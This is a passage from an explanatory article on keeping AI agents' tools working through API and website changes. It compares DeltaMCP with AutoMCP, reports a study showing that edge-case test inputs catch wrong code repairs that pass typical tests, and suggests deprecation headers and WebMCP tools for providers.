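Pujara and colleagues trained the model on Azure's storage API and tested it on five updates to another Azure API. They compared DeltaMCP with AutoMCP, which regenerates every tool. DeltaMCP changed far fewer tools and produced code of more consistent quality, while AutoMCP sometimes lost parameters.

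The efficiency results are less convincing. The paper gives DeltaMCP's memory use as about 12% in one place and about 12 megabytes in another, and the comparison is unclear. Twelve megabytes can't include a language model with billions of parameters. The researchers generated the test servers with AutoMCP, so the servers presumably had no custom code to lose. The quality score covers whether the code compiles, works and matches the specification, but not whether custom code survives.

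Like any comparison of definitions, DeltaMCP also misses changes in behaviour that the specification doesn't record.

### Testing a repair before accepting it

A repair that runs without errors may still be wrong. *Accepted but Wrong* describes a November 2026 experiment on how many wrong repairs pass a test before release. Its 73 tasks cover 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite, so the results may not carry over exactly to websites or remote APIs.

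One of the changes makes Python's `sum()` function add decimal numbers more accurately. This causes trouble for a company that compares new totals with old ones stored in a ledger, because adding 0.1 ten times used to give 0.9999999999999999 and now gives 1.0. Suppose a model repairs the program by switching to `math.fsum`, another accurate function. A test that adds 10, 20 and 30 passes, since every method gives 60. A test that adds 0.1 ten times and compares the result with the ledger fails, because `math.fsum` also returns 1.0.

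The second test is an edge-case input, chosen because the documented change affects it. To measure the value of such inputs, the researchers wrote a menu of possible code fragments for each task and ran every combination. They then counted how many of the wrong programs passed the tests in 52 of the tasks:

| Test inputs | Wrong programs that passed |
|---|---|
| Typical inputs | 41.0% |
| Typical inputs and one edge case from the release note | 6.5% |

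The edge case didn't make the tests reject any more correct programs. The 41.0% is a share of all the wrong options on the menu, not of the repairs that models chose, so it depends on which options the researchers included. With a larger menu, the share fell from 27.8% to 4.5%. The size of the reduction is therefore more informative than either starting figure.

Edge cases also helped when models chose from the first menu. With typical inputs, 23.3% of Qwen3-8B's attempts ended in a wrong repair that passed. Adding the edge case lowered that share to 5.7%, and lowered gpt-oss-20b's from 18.1% to 2.0%.

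In a further experiment, models wrote whole programs. The table includes only wrong programs that ran without error on the typical input:

| Model | Wrong programs | Passed typical inputs | Passed with the edge case added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

Only 23 of the 199 GPT-5.6-luna programs that ran were wrong, but those were much harder to catch. Across all its attempts, the share of wrong programs that passed fell from 8.2% to 5.8%. A stronger model may make fewer but subtler mistakes, although 23 programs are too few to establish that.

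One edge case tests only one value, so a repair can pass it and still use the wrong limit for a value next to it. The researchers tested this with 297 wrong programs designed to match the old results on typical inputs. Of these, 31 passed the edge case, 24 passed three inputs written by GPT-5.6-luna, and only 10 passed both.

GPT-5.6-luna wrote its inputs from the release note and a description of the task, without access to the repair. On the first menu, its three inputs let 7.0% of wrong programs through, almost as few as the researchers' own edge case. But when the researchers kept only the inputs where, by the model's judgment, the old result still applied, the share rose to 15.7%, because this filter removed many of the inputs that revealed the change.

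The expected results came from running the old program on the old software, which is safer than asking the repairing model for them. When gpt-oss-20b supplied its own test cases, 65% of its correct programs failed them because the expected answers were wrong.

A team can use the same approach with a tool or website, but the old version may no longer be available. For an API, the team can take the expected results from saved responses. For the kettle script, a person can read the correct price from the page. It's best to test the script on a kettle that's on sale, because with only one price listed, the team can't tell whether the script picks the right one.

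### What providers can do

Providers can prevent much of this repair work by keeping old versions available, as Stripe does, and announcing shutdowns well in advance, as OpenAI did with the Assistants API. They can also give notice in their HTTP responses with two standard headers. `Deprecation` marks an endpoint that users should stop using, and `Sunset` gives the date when it is likely to stop working. The program that runs an agent can log both headers and alert the agent's owner while calls still succeed.

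When an old version ends, a clear error is better than silent acceptance. A service that receives `delay_days` could reject the call and name `delay_days_override` as the replacement. This also avoids the problem with general advice to remove unknown parameters. Reusing an old name for a new function is especially harmful, as the experiment with the Beijing price tool showed. A release note could include one input for which the old and new versions give different results, so every customer has an edge case to test.

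Website owners can give controls stable labels and identifiers that don't depend on styling. A script can then use the same label that an agent reads in the accessibility tree.

WebMCP lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. The page registers its tool definitions, and the agent calls a tool instead of looking for buttons. Engineers at Google and Microsoft proposed WebMCP, and a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium took up the specification. Google opened an early preview in Chrome in February 2026, when WebMCP was still a draft and not a web standard.

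The kettle shop could offer a tool called `search_products`. Moving the search box into a menu would then not affect an agent that uses the tool. But the shop could still rename the tool's parameters or reword its description, which are the same kinds of drift that affect any other MCP tool. The shop could also change its checkout page and forget to update the matching tool. Running the same test orders through both before each release would reveal the mismatch.
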